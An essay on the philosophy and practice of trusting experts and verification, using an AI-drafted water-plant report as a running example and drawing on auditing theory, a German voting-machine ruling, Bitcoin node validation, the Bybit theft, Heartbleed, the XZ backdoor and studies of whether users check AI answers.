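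So Goldman is right about fields where failures are common, visible and quick to appear, while Levy is right about fields where results take decades or a well-funded campaign disputes them. The water plant is somewhere in between. If the resident finds that four of the eleven plants the council's engineer passed have since failed, she has good reason to doubt him, even if she knows no engineering. But unless she visits the plants herself, she has to trust whoever reported the failures. If none of the eleven has failed, that may only be because such plants rarely fail.

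### Relying on AI through certified specialists

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that attempts to explain AI systems to users have largely failed, and that domain experts should verify the systems' outputs instead. Specialists would pass their confidence in the systems on to the public through a "reliance-trust chain", in which non-experts rely on outputs validated by certified experts they already trust. They define trust as psychological confidence, and reliance as practical dependence on consistent performance and verifiable outputs. They compare non-experts to patients who take a prescription without understanding pharmacology because they trust their doctor and pharmacist.

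Levy's chain starts from trust that laypeople already have, which assumes an answer to the problem Goldman was trying to solve. Levy might reply that nobody can do better than extend the trust they have. But the chain does not help a resident who is unsure which engineer to believe, and it would pass on misplaced trust as easily as well-placed trust.

The proposal also assumes that certified specialists will catch an AI system's mistakes. Afroogh and colleagues themselves cite a neuroradiology study in which GPT-4's fluent explanations encouraged deference even when its recommendations were wrong. Like one of the guru's followers, a specialist who signs whatever the system produces gives laypeople no further reason to trust its answer.

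The comparison with prescriptions also makes the forecast seem easier to check than it is. Many patients take the same drug and doctors can see how they fare, whereas the forecast for the water plant will be tested only once, over ten years. Afroogh and colleagues call for standard tests and audit trails of how accurate predictions turn out to be. If councils published these for the specialists as well as for the AI systems, the resident could consult their track records before deciding whether to trust either.

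## The view that checking only moves trust to someone else

When a specialist signs off the water report, the resident can't judge the specialist's work any better than she could judge the AI system's. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) thinks people are in this position about most of what they believe. He believes without evidence, for example, that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could look into some of these things, but life is too short to look into them all, and some may be beyond him. After struggling with first-year calculus, he suspects he could never follow the case for relativity, however long he tried.

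Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. The resident may know that the engineer is licensed and spent three weeks on the report. In Hardwig's view, this is evidence about the engineer, not the plant. Learning that an engineer made the case for the plant's safety does not make that case any stronger. A chain of people citing one another must end with somebody who has examined the pumps.

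Hardwig called this kind of trust blind in a 1991 article, because the believer does not have the reasons that justify the belief. According to *Contextual Trust* (2023), Hardwig's article says an expert must be truthful, competent, careful and aware of the limits of their own knowledge. The layperson therefore relies on the expert's character as well as their skill.

Hardwig thinks refusing to rely on experts would be worse. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Laypeople may raise objections, but they must let experts decide whether those objections are any good. They can reasonably refuse to defer if an expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or covering for colleagues. Hardwig notes that bias matters less among experts, because they can test one another's arguments and identify who is biased.

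Experts also depend on one another. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. Building the equipment and collecting the data took about 100 person-years, and one group of 40 physicists and technicians spent another 60 person-years analysing about a third of the data. Many of the authors could not have said how the team arrived at a given number in the report. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows the result.

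Trust among physicists may not be a good model for the resident's trust in the council, though. *An Ecology of Epistemic Authority* (2011) contrasts trust within science with the distrust people feel when an unaccountable institution imposes knowledge on them. It argues that Hardwig's account applies less well to democratic life than many have assumed.

### Whether an expert's word is evidence

In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi (2007) rejects Hardwig's claim that laypeople have no evidence. Almassi says that if the resident has good reason to believe that the engineer has good reason to think the plant is sound, then the resident's reason is itself evidence that the plant is sound.

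In *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, Moretti sets out an argument from Almassi that uses Hardwig's own point about experts. Suppose the engineer took the alloy's corrosion rate from a colleague. If an expert's word is not evidence, the engineer has no evidence for that rate either. But Hardwig says the resident's deference is rational because she has reason to think the engineer has evidence.

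Moretti also offers a proof. Let W be the engineer's word that the plant is sound, K the engineer's having strong evidence for this, and S the plant's being sound. The engineer's word makes it more likely that the plant is sound if three conditions hold:

1. P(K | W) > P(K)
2. P(S | K) > P(S)
3. P(S | W and K) ≥ P(S | K), and P(S | W and not K) ≥ P(S | not K)

The first two conditions are that the engineer's word makes it more likely that the engineer has strong evidence, and that such evidence makes it more likely that the plant is sound. The third is that the engineer's word does not also count against the plant's soundness in some other way. This condition could fail if councils hired outside engineers only when their own staff already suspected a fault. A signature would then be a sign of a possible fault as well as of an examination, and the proof would no longer guarantee that the signature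 should reassure anyone.

Moretti grants that Hardwig could say he meant evidence for the community as a whole. The engineer's signature adds nothing to what engineers collectively know about the plant. But Moretti points out that this makes Hardwig's claim much less interesting. The resident is also deciding what she herself should believe, not what the community should. Her trust is blind in that she cannot see the engineer's reasons, but she still has evidence about the plant.

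### Who checks the checker?

The quality of that evidence depends on the engineer, so the resident may want somebody to check the engineer too. Hardwig doubts that this would make the resident any more independent. A patient can ask other doctors which cardiologist is best, but Hardwig says a patient who does this has "only extended and refined" their reliance on doctors.

The sociologist Susan Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, finds that people throughout modern economies hand over their money, health and safety to strangers whom they cannot watch or evaluate. To protect themselves, they rely on what Shapiro calls guardians of trust, such as licensing boards, auditors, inspectors and insurers. But the guardians are also strangers with specialist knowledge and room for discretion, so they can abuse trust in the same ways. Society responds by appointing more guardians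 to watch them. "So who guards the guardians?" Shapiro asks. "Trust does." She compares adding these further guardians to throwing good money after bad.

Adding guardians does not always add scrutiny. Shapiro mentions sellers of low-grade securities in the 1980s who bought a guarantee from a reputable insurance company. Overworked credit analysts had no time to study the project, so they relied on the insurer's reputation and gave the securities a good rating. Overlapping guardians can protect people when one fails, but if they depend on one another, one failure can cause others.

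### Whether the regress can stop

A regress like this is vicious if no step can provide any support until the next one has. This one would be vicious if the engineer's word counted for nothing until someone had checked the engineer, because the same would be true of every later checker. But Moretti's conditions require only that the engineer's word make it more likely that the engineer has good evidence. Doubts about the engineer weaken the support that a pass provides, but don't necessarily eliminate it.

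Suppose that 20% of reports are faulty, and that a careful engineer catches 90% of faults while a careless one signs everything. If the resident thinks her engineer is equally likely to be either, a pass lowers the chance that the report is faulty from 20% to 12.1%. If a licensing board's inspections make her 90% sure that the engineer is careful, the chance falls to 4.5%. An auditor of the board might make her 98% sure, which would lower it to 2.9%. Complete certainty would lower it only to 2.4%, because even a careful engineer misses a tenth of faults. Each further check makes less difference, so at some point it is reasonable to stop.

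This shows that the regress need not undermine trust, but the resident still needs some reason to trust the board. A track record that anyone can read can give her one without another expert's opinion.

Cross-checks by parties with opposite interests can help too, such as an insurer that would have to pay for a failure and a residents' group that wants a new plant. If both examine the report and find it sound, the resident has some reason to believe them even if she thinks neither is impartial. But they must reach their conclusions separately. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that evaluating the evidence for oneself is still the right ideal for experts, even if it is not for everyone else.

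Liability gives the engineer a reason not to sign carelessly, since the engineer must pay if the filter beds crack. But the resident then has to trust the courts to enforce payment and the engineer to have the money. Shapiro gives the example of early surety bonds, whose backers showed courts that they were solvent at the start but might not be when somebody made a claim years later. Likewise, an engineer who can pay when signing a ten-year forecast may not be able to when it fails. Some think insurance encourages engineers to be careless, while others think it improves standards because insurers often inspect the work they cover.

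Shapiro says that people rarely take their many opportunities to abuse trust, though she does not settle why. Her account explains why no set of guardians can remove the need for trust, but it does not show that this trust is usually misplaced.

### Checking the paperwork

A check may also fail to examine what the public cares about. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made this charge in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing through British public life. Large organisations do too much for an outsider to inspect directly, so auditors examine their internal control systems. Power calls this the "control of control". At the water plant, an auditor might confirm that the council has a procedure for reviewing AI reports, that a licensed engineer followed it and that the right people signed the forms, and still not learn whether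 the filter beds are cracking.

Power thinks that organisations then reshape their work to make it easy to audit, and that audits can reassure people without giving them much information about quality. When an audit fails, the usual response is to demand more or better auditing. The number of guardians in Shapiro's account grows in much the same way.

Power interprets what auditing has become, but he does not measure how many faults such audits miss. Auditing a system can be sensible if the system works. For example, if the council regularly plants known errors in reports to see whether its engineers find them, an auditor who examines the results learns something about every report those engineers review. An auditor who only counts signatures learns little, because careless engineers can sign forms too.

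The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that demands for accountability can make professionals less trustworthy. Targets and record-keeping take time away from the work. Officials tend to choose performance indicators that are easy to measure, which gives professionals a reason to improve the indicator at the expense of the work. If the council judges engineers by how many reports they review each month, they have a reason to spend three days on each report instead of three weeks.

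Shapiro had described similar drawbacks. Making professionals liable for failures can lead doctors to order unnecessary tests. Rotating staff makes it harder for them to collude, but the organisation loses experience. The rules that keep reporters from inserting their opinions also stop them from telling readers what they know. She quotes a journalist who says that the conventions of the trade sometimes oblige reporters to print a statement they know to be a lie, without contradicting it.

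O'Neill wants what she calls intelligent accountability, in which independent people with enough time and experience judge the substance of the work and report on it. This would address much of Power's complaint, but it would give the inspectors more discretion, so the public would have to trust them more.

### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

The regress is harder to stop in some fields than in others. A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic has got the car running again. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that some fields, which he calls cognitive islands, have no such test, so it takes expertise to find an expert. His examples include moral and aesthetic judgment. People with poor judgment in such a field are likely to choose poor advisers, and then poor advisers to check those advisers.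 Levy's claim that laypeople can only extend trust they already have seems most plausible in these fields.

Water engineering is not a cognitive island, but it can resemble one until a plant fails. One response is to make experts explain their decisions in public. Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) that this can damage their work, because many of an expert's reasons make sense only to people with the same training. Experts who must justify themselves to outsiders may deceive them by inventing reasons they will accept, or may make only decisions they can justify to outsiders. Suppose an engineer suspects a filter bed because of a pattern in the corrosion tests that only other engineers would recognise, although every reading is within the legal limit. At a public meeting, the engineer would find it easier to defend passing the plant than condemning it.

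Nguyen accepts that transparency also exposes corruption and bias, so he sees a trade-off. How much transparency is worthwhile depends on whether the public has more to fear from dishonest experts or from honest ones who cannot use their full judgment. The engineer could use more of that judgment by explaining the technical reasons to another engineer with no ties to the council, but the resident would then have to trust the second engineer too.

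### When adding a checker helps

Someone who accepts all of this can still think that some people deserve more trust than others. Hardwig says that a layperson who ends up with a lesser expert is still better off than one who relies on their own opinion. The engineer's check likewise helps the resident if the engineer is better than the AI system at spotting faults, or has less to gain than the firm from calling the plant safe. It helps even if the engineer is not the better judge overall, as long as they catch some of the system's mistakes.

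But even a checker who catches some mistakes can leave the public worse off if everyone else becomes less careful. Nguyen has also described trust as an unquestioning attitude. *Contextual Trust* gives the example of a climber who trusts a rope and does not keep wondering whether it will hold. Similarly, council staff who used to read the AI system's drafts and send back mistakes may stop once they know an engineer will check.

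Let e₀ be the share of faulty reports that would reach the public without an engineer, and e₁ the share that reach the engineer once there is one. If the engineer never rejects a sound report, a passed report is less likely to be wrong than an unchecked one used to be when the engineer's detection rate, d, satisfies

d > (e₁ − e₀) / (e₁(1 − e₀))

If the others are as careful as before, e₁ equals e₀ and any detection rate above zero helps. But if their carelessness raises the share of faulty reports from 20% to 30%, the engineer has to catch about 42% of the faulty reports to offset the increase. If the engineer caught 30%, the resident would face a 23.1% chance that a passed report was wrong, compared with 20% if the council had never hired an engineer.

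## The view that people must be able to check for themselves, and its test in cryptocurrency

On the most demanding of the four views, people must be able to check a claim themselves, and expert approval is no substitute. This may appeal to people who see every added checker as one more stranger to trust. Hardly anyone could meet this standard for every claim, for the reasons Hardwig gave, but a constitutional court has required it for elections, and the users of one cryptocurrency have made it their motto.

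### Voting computers in Germany

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people in five states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored the votes only electronically. A federal technical institute had tested sample machines and the interior ministry had approved them, but the ministry refused to release the test reports, citing the manufacturer's trade secrets. Two people challenged the election. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* held that using these machines was unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

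The court's main reason was that voters hand over state power in an election, so they need "well-founded trust" that the result reflects their votes. This is close to what philosophers call warrant. The officials' own duty to run the election properly does not make voters' trust well-founded. The court added that elections in a republic concern all citizens, so monitoring them cannot be left to specialists alone. It also worried that one altered program can change the votes on every machine that runs it, whereas falsifying paper ballots takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

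Nedap's voting machines displayed a confirmation when they registered a vote, and they printed the totals. But people could use the totals only to check that a machine had processed as many votes as there were voters. Officials could reread the memory after the election, but they would get back whatever the machine had stored, right or wrong.

The court also ruled that official testing could not make up for this. Publishing the test reports and the software's source code would have mostly satisfied the followers of Mill who think openness to expert challenge is enough, but the court ruled that it would do little for ordinary voters, because only specialists could evaluate what was published.

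The ruling still allows voting machines if, for example, each machine prints a paper record that the voter can inspect and officials can later recount. The court left open whether other technical methods would do. It accepts postal voting, which is harder for the public to monitor, because postal voting lets more people vote. It did not accept getting a quick result as a reason to give up public checking. The court let the 2005 result stand because nothing suggested that the machines had malfunctioned or been manipulated. The judges were deciding what a legitimate election requires, and they did not claim that Germans had no reason to believe the 2005 result.

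Even with paper ballots, a voter can watch the count at only one polling station and must rely on other people for the rest. But anyone can count paper ballots without training, so she can judge the other counters' work as well as they can judge hers, and she does not face the novice-expert problem. Election audits and verifiable ballots are designed to keep this advantage when machines do the counting. Readers of the water report cannot have the same advantage, because no town can design a filter bed so that anyone can see when it will crack.

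### What a Bitcoin user can verify

"Don't trust, verify" is a maxim among users of Bitcoin, a digital currency. Nakamoto proposed the currency in the 2008 paper *Bitcoin* so that people could pay one another online without a bank, relying on "cryptographic proof instead of trust". Bitcoin records payments in a public ledger called a blockchain. Computers known as miners gather new transactions into blocks and compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. The winner receives newly issued bitcoins.

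A full node is a program that downloads every block and checks it against all of Bitcoin's rules. It confirms, for example, that the owner of the coins signed each payment, that nobody has already spent them, and that the miner has not created more bitcoins than the rules allow. *Bitcoin Core Validation*, a guide on bitcoin.org to one such program, compares the program's user to a scientist who repeats an experiment instead of trusting the people who first did it.

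The comparison is generous to users, because the program repeats the experiment and most users could not tell whether it did so correctly. They depend on programmers who have read the code, and on volunteers who certify that the program people download matches it. The German court found a similar safeguard, published source code, inadequate. A layperson who runs a full node does not have to trust banks, and largely does not have to trust miners, but still relies on experts.

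A full node cannot rule out every kind of fraud either. A miner with enough computing power can replace recent blocks with a version that omits a payment it made. Nakamoto calculated how this risk falls as miners add blocks after the one containing the payment. If the attacker has 10% of the network's computing power, its chance of success is below 0.1% after five blocks, but if it has 30%, the recipient must wait for 24 blocks to get the same assurance.

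A full copy of the ledger takes up hundreds of gigabytes, so phone wallets often use a light client. This downloads only the 80-byte header of each block and gets proof from a full node that a block includes a given payment. The proof uses hashes, which are short fingerprints of data that change if the data changes. When a miner makes a block, the miner's software hashes each transaction, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, which goes into the header.

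With 4,096 transactions this takes 12 rounds, because 4,096 is 2 to the power of 12. The full node sends the light client 12 hashes, one for each round. The client combines the first with the hash of its own payment, combines the result with the second, and so on. If it ends up with the hash in the header, the payment is in the block. O'Reilly's *Chapter 7. The Blockchain* gives the size of a hash as 32 bytes, so the proof is only 384 bytes long, while a block of 4,096 transactions would be about a megabyte.

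But this proves only that the payment is in the ledger, not that the payer had the money or that the block obeys the other rules. Nakamoto acknowledges that the user of a light client "can't check the transaction for himself" and has to infer from the blocks added later that the network has accepted it. Similarly, the resident could confirm that a page belongs to the published water report without knowing whether the page is right.

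### How people connect in practice

Many users don't run even a light client. Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who created the messaging app Signal, built two small applications on Ethereum, another large blockchain, to learn how such applications worked. *My first impressions of web3* (Marlinspike, 2022) reports that almost all of them read the blockchain through one of two companies, Infura and Alchemy. MetaMask, a popular wallet, asked Infura for the user's balance and another company for the user's recent transactions. The wallet did not verify the answers. The companies did not sign them either, so a user who received a false answer could not prove it afterwards.

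Marlinspike also made an NFT, a digital collectible whose ownership the blockchain records, with a picture that changed depending on who viewed it. After a few days the marketplace OpenSea removed it, and it also disappeared from Marlinspike's own wallet. The blockchain still showed who owned it, and anybody with a full node could have confirmed this, but the wallet displayed whatever OpenSea reported. Marlinspike's explanation is that people do not want to run their own servers, not even enthusiasts or software companies.

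Most holders still leave the checking to others. Bitcoin had many millions of holders in 2025, when public trackers counted roughly 20,000 full nodes that accepted outside connections, though there were other nodes they could not detect. That year, funds listed on US stock exchanges held over a million bitcoins for investors who owned only shares in the funds and so had no bitcoin payments of their own to verify.

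Newer tools have made checking much easier. Ethereum stopped using mining in 2022, and a rotating committee of 512 randomly chosen participants now signs its block headers. A light client can check those signatures and then require a proof, like the 12 hashes, for every answer from a company such as Infura. A wallet that included a light client would detect a false balance, as long as most of the committee was honest. However, MetaMask still used Infura by default in 2025, and few users change default settings.

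Validity proofs are short cryptographic proofs that a computation followed given rules, and a phone can check one without repeating the computation. In *How to verify computation with a rational network*, Jain, Saxena and colleagues (2016) considered such methods too computationally demanding for many purposes. By 2025 several teams could produce a proof for most Ethereum blocks within the 12 seconds before the next block. These proofs close the main gap in light clients, because they let the user check that a block obeyed every rule and not only that it contains a certain payment. The user still relies on specialists to find mistakes in the proof software, which few people can read.

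### The verifier's dilemma

Miners are paid to add blocks, and the network depends on their checking the previous block first. On 4 July 2015, a small miner that had not upgraded its software produced a block that broke a new, stricter rule about signatures. Bitcoin had just adopted the rule, after miners of 95% of recent blocks signalled that they would enforce it. According to a bitcoin.org alert quoted by CryptoCoinsNews, miners with roughly half the network's mining power were not fully checking blocks and built on the invalid one, although they had promised to enforce the rule. The split lasted six blocks, according to BitMEX's *A complete history of Bitcoin's consensus forks*.

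The developer Peter Todd explained the miners' motive on the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist. The header of a new block often arrives some seconds before a miner can get the whole block and check it. A miner who starts on the next block without waiting earns slightly more, which matters because profit margins are so low.

Also in 2015, Luu, Teutsch and colleagues named this problem the verifier's dilemma. For a miner who cares only about money, checking a block is worthwhile if

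p × L > c

where p is the chance that the block is invalid, L is what the miner would lose by building on it, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose the loss would be $10,000 and one block in 100,000 is invalid. Checking is then worth only ten cents a block. And the more carefully everyone else checks, the fewer invalid blocks there are and the less reason any one miner has to check. Wilcox (2015) imagines a miner called Charlie the Cheapskate, who skips the checks while all the others do them. Charlie comes out ahead, and each of the others can see that.

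The longer checking takes, the bigger the head start a miner gets by skipping it. In *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020) modelled Ethereum when it still had miners, who were not paid for checking. In one example there are ten equally powerful miners, a new block appears every 12 seconds, and checking a block takes 3.18 seconds. If one miner skips the checks, it produces about 12% of the blocks instead of 10%. The effect was small for Ethereum's actual blocks in 2020, but it would have grown with larger ones.

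Jain and colleagues point out that if miners all skip the checks, Ethereum might still reach consensus on an incorrect ledger. The number of miners who agreed would then be no evidence that they were right, as with the guru's followers in Goldman's example.

Faster checking reduces the problem. In the same ten-miner example, Alharby and colleagues find that checking transactions on four processors at once roughly halves the advantage of skipping the checks. They also simulate a special node that deliberately publishes invalid blocks, so that miners who don't check lose money by building on them. Fines for cheating work less well on their own. *It Takes Two* (2024) describes a system for outsourcing AI computations in which there is always some chance that the party doing the work cheats and that the verifier doesn't check. This is because checking would waste money if nobody cheated, and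 cheating would be profitable if nobody checked.

Ordinary users make the same calculation with less at stake. Someone with $50 in a phone wallet has little to gain from running a full node, and even *Bitcoin Core Validation* says the risk of not running one may be acceptable for small amounts.

### The Bybit theft

People with a great deal at stake can also fail to check. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in Ethereum's currency from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft up to then, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The money was in a wallet that could pay out only if several people approved, and Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was one of those who approved the transaction.

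The thieves had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the wallet's software, and used this access to alter the web page on which Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer, but the transaction the staff were signing gave the thieves control of the wallet. Each signer also had a separate hardware device meant to protect against this kind of deception. But the devices displayed the transaction as code that the signers could not read, and the signers approved it.

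Every full node on Ethereum correctly accepted the transaction, because the signatures were genuine and it broke no rule. A validity proof would have confirmed the same thing. The signers needed to know whether the transaction did what they intended, which no node can check.

The transaction was checkable, since a specialist could have decoded the data on the devices and discovered the fraud. But the people whose job was to check it lacked either the skill or the tools. Requiring several signatures did not help much, because all the signers relied on the same false web page. The signers had the chance to check for themselves, as the maxim requires. The German court's standard is stricter because it requires that people be able to understand what they are checking.

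### The argument from the mere option to verify

Bitcoin's defenders can accept that most people never verify anything and still argue that operators behave because anyone could check on them. This is one reason to keep the cost of running a full node low, even if that means fewer transactions and higher fees. Lopp describes this trade-off in *Securing Your Financial Sovereignty* and warns users that leaving verification to others means giving up their independence.

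The 2015 split offers some evidence for this reply. *Bitcoin Core Validation* says that the miners at fault probably had more than half the network's computing power and could have kept deceiving light clients indefinitely. They gave up the invalid chain, and over $37,500 in income, only because they wanted to stay compatible with people who ran full nodes. The people running full nodes therefore protected light-client users as well. The case is weaker evidence about deliberate fraud, because the miners had made a mistake and did not plan to profit from it.

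Being able to check would also not have been enough on its own. Full nodes were actually rejecting the invalid blocks, and losing the business of the people who ran them would have cost the miners money. If everyone could have run a full node but nobody had, the miners would have had no one to stay compatible with. *Bitcoin Core Validation* suggests that one person who verifies might be enough to protect ten or even a hundred who don't, but notes that nobody knows the number.

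In one version of Jain and colleagues' system for outsourcing computations, at least one participant must be able and willing to check each solution in full and to challenge it if it is wrong. The system also makes challenges easy to judge. If the task is to multiply two huge tables of numbers, a challenger picks out one wrong entry in the answer and lists the running totals that lead to the right one. The other side must then find a faulty step in that list, so the network has to check only a single multiplication and addition. Engineers who disagree about a filter bed usually cannot reduce their dispute to such a simple check.

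People who don't verify must also learn of the problem and be able to act on it. Nakamoto suggested that full nodes could send alerts to light clients, which would then download the suspect block and check it. During the 2015 split, however, odinn (2015) asked in *Fork of invalid blocks due to BIP66 violations* how an average user of a light wallet would learn of it or know what to do. Marlinspike doubts that users can easily leave a company that misbehaves, since everyone they deal with may still be using it. People can run their own email servers, for example, but Gmail will still handle the other end of most of their conversations.

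Finally, the few who verify must see the same thing as everyone else. This is true of a block, which is public, but a company like Infura answers each user separately. Suppose 1% of its users verify its answers. If it lied to 500 users chosen at random, the chance that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If it lied to ten, the chance would be 9.6%, and if it lied to a single rich customer, 1%. The chance would be zero if the company could tell who verifies and lied only to the others. The Bybit thieves likewise wrote the altered code to act only on Bybit's wallet, so another Safe customer who carefully checked a payment that week would have found nothing wrong.

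## Whether anyone checks what can be checked

People who run full nodes protect Bitcoin users who don't, but no similar group checks the water report. Checking it would take a competent engineer weeks, and every resident would benefit, including those who did nothing to arrange it. So anyone who could check the report or pay for a check has a reason to leave it to someone else.

### The volunteer's dilemma

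*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models situations in which one person's effort is enough to benefit a whole group. Suppose n engineers live in the town, and each decides whether to check the report without knowing what the others will do. An engineer who checks loses c in effort, and every engineer gains b if at least one of them checks, where b is larger than c. An engineer who checks therefore ends up with b − c, while one who doesn't gets b if somebody else checks and nothing otherwise.

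If the others were certain to check, an engineer would do better to stay at home, and if they were certain not to, the engineer would do better to check. When all of them behave alike, the only stable outcome is that each checks with a probability that makes the two choices equally good. If q is the chance that any one engineer does not check, this happens when

b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

It follows that qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, so the chance that nobody checks, qⁿ, is

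(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If a check costs a tenth of what it is worth to each engineer, the results are:

| Potential checkers | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 22.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

A lone engineer would always check. Adding more engineers makes a check less likely, although the chance that nobody checks never rises above 10%.

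The model's assumption that a check is worth its cost to a single person is optimistic. Suppose a check costs $15,000 and is worth $50 to each of 20,000 residents. It is worth $1 million to the town, but no resident would pay for it alone. Towns usually solve this by having the council pay, but here the council has already staked its reputation on the report.

In other ways the model is too pessimistic. Ginzburg (2025) notes in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* that people in experiments volunteer less often in larger groups, but larger groups are not usually more likely to end up without a volunteer. One reason may be that some people like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave $10 to all but one member of each group and asked who would give up a small sum to help the one left out. Only the first volunteer had to pay. Between 15% and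 36% of subjects volunteered at the first possible moment, most often when helping cost $1 and the experimenters announced who had paid. If 15% of potential checkers are like this, a group of ten has an 80% chance of including at least one, and a group of fifty almost certainly does.

Bergstrom and colleagues think such people explain the success of Wikipedia and of Linux, an operating system that thousands of programmers have worked on unpaid. But their subjects were asked to give up only a few dollars, which is much less than three weeks of engineering. When helping anonymously cost $4 instead of $1, 40% would not help even if nobody else could, up from 21%.

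Everyone in the model is also alike. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018), in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, argue that groups whose members differ can escape the problem. If one person has much more to lose than the rest, or can check much more easily, everyone can see who ought to act. An insurer that would have to pay if a water plant failed is in that position.

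Finally, a real check may not settle the matter. In Ginzburg's model, people who put in more effort are more likely to establish a fact, and they share what they find with their contacts. When people have more contacts, each puts in less effort. They still end up better informed about easy facts, such as how a politician voted, but worse informed about hard ones, such as whether the politician is corrupt. Whether a filter bed will last ten years is also hard to establish.

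### Many eyes in open-source software

Anyone may read the code of open-source software, so it is a good test of how often people check what they can. The programmer Eric Raymond was optimistic, writing in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

OpenSSL is an open-source program that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a mistake later named Heartbleed. Browsers could ask a server to send back a short message to show that the connection was still open, but the program did not check that the message was as long as the browser claimed. An attacker could send one character, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive other data from the server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. No one noticed the mistake until April 2014, when about half a million secure websites were open to attack.

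One of OpenSSL's developers had reviewed the faulty code before its release and missed the mistake, so this was partly a failure of detection. But few others seem to have looked closely. The project had one full-time worker and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although many of the companies that relied on it could easily have paid for an audit. Two teams doing paid security work eventually found the mistake within weeks of each other. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found it while reading the code line by line, and engineers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it while improving a testing tool. Afterwards, large technology companies pledged millions of dollars for OpenSSL and similar projects.

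The XZ backdoor of 2024 was deliberate. Most Linux systems include XZ, a set of tools for compressing files that a single unpaid programmer had maintained for years. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years and gained the authority to release new versions. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions that could give an attacker control of many Linux servers.

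Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident about five weeks after the first of these releases. He was measuring the speed of database software when he noticed that logging in to his test machine took half a second longer than it should have. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March, before the backdoor had reached the stable versions of the main Linux systems. He said that finding it had taken a lot of coincidences.

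Open code helped here, because an outsider to XZ could investigate it and prove what was wrong. But a curious reader of the public code would probably have missed the attack. Jia Tan had hidden the harmful program in files that looked like test data, and had put the instructions that activated it in the packages people download but not in the public code. The attack also exploited a project that hardly anyone was watching. Someone who plants a fault, unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, can choose a place where a check is unlikely.

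### Whether users of AI check its answers

People rarely open the sources under an AI answer, even though doing so takes seconds, and time and effort should therefore deter them much less than they do with an audit. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. Google gave an AI summary for 18% of their searches, and they clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there was not. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that this gap remained after they allowed for the type of search and individual habits, though their data cannot show that the summaries caused it.

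Many of those searches probably weren't worth checking. But people also check little when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, with a click rate of only about 12%.

In surveys, people say they check much more often. According to Press Gazette, 42% of people who get news from chatbots said in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey that they always or often click through to the original sources. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used AI systems, 38% said they always verify what they are told and 11% said they never do. These surveys cover different people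 and activities from Pew's, but there are also reasons to discount the answers. Some of the people who told Ryser and colleagues that they always verify also admitted to relying uncritically on AI summaries. The researcher Amy Ross Arguedas points out in the Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026) that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds better.

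Citations can increase people's trust in an answer even if nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some answers had no citations, some had relevant ones, and some had citations that the researchers had taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers with relevant citations most. Five citations did not increase trust more than one did. Participants checked the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, even though the researchers counted hovering over a citation to see its web address as a check. When people did check random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations.

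Software can require people to approve an AI system's work, but it cannot make them examine it. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) report on an AI literature-review tool that required users to approve its work at checkpoints before going on. Of 63 participants, 22 would have trusted the tool's output without additional checking, 19 had little trust in unchecked output, and 22 were neutral. Those who expected the tool to save them more time tended to be more willing to trust it unchecked.

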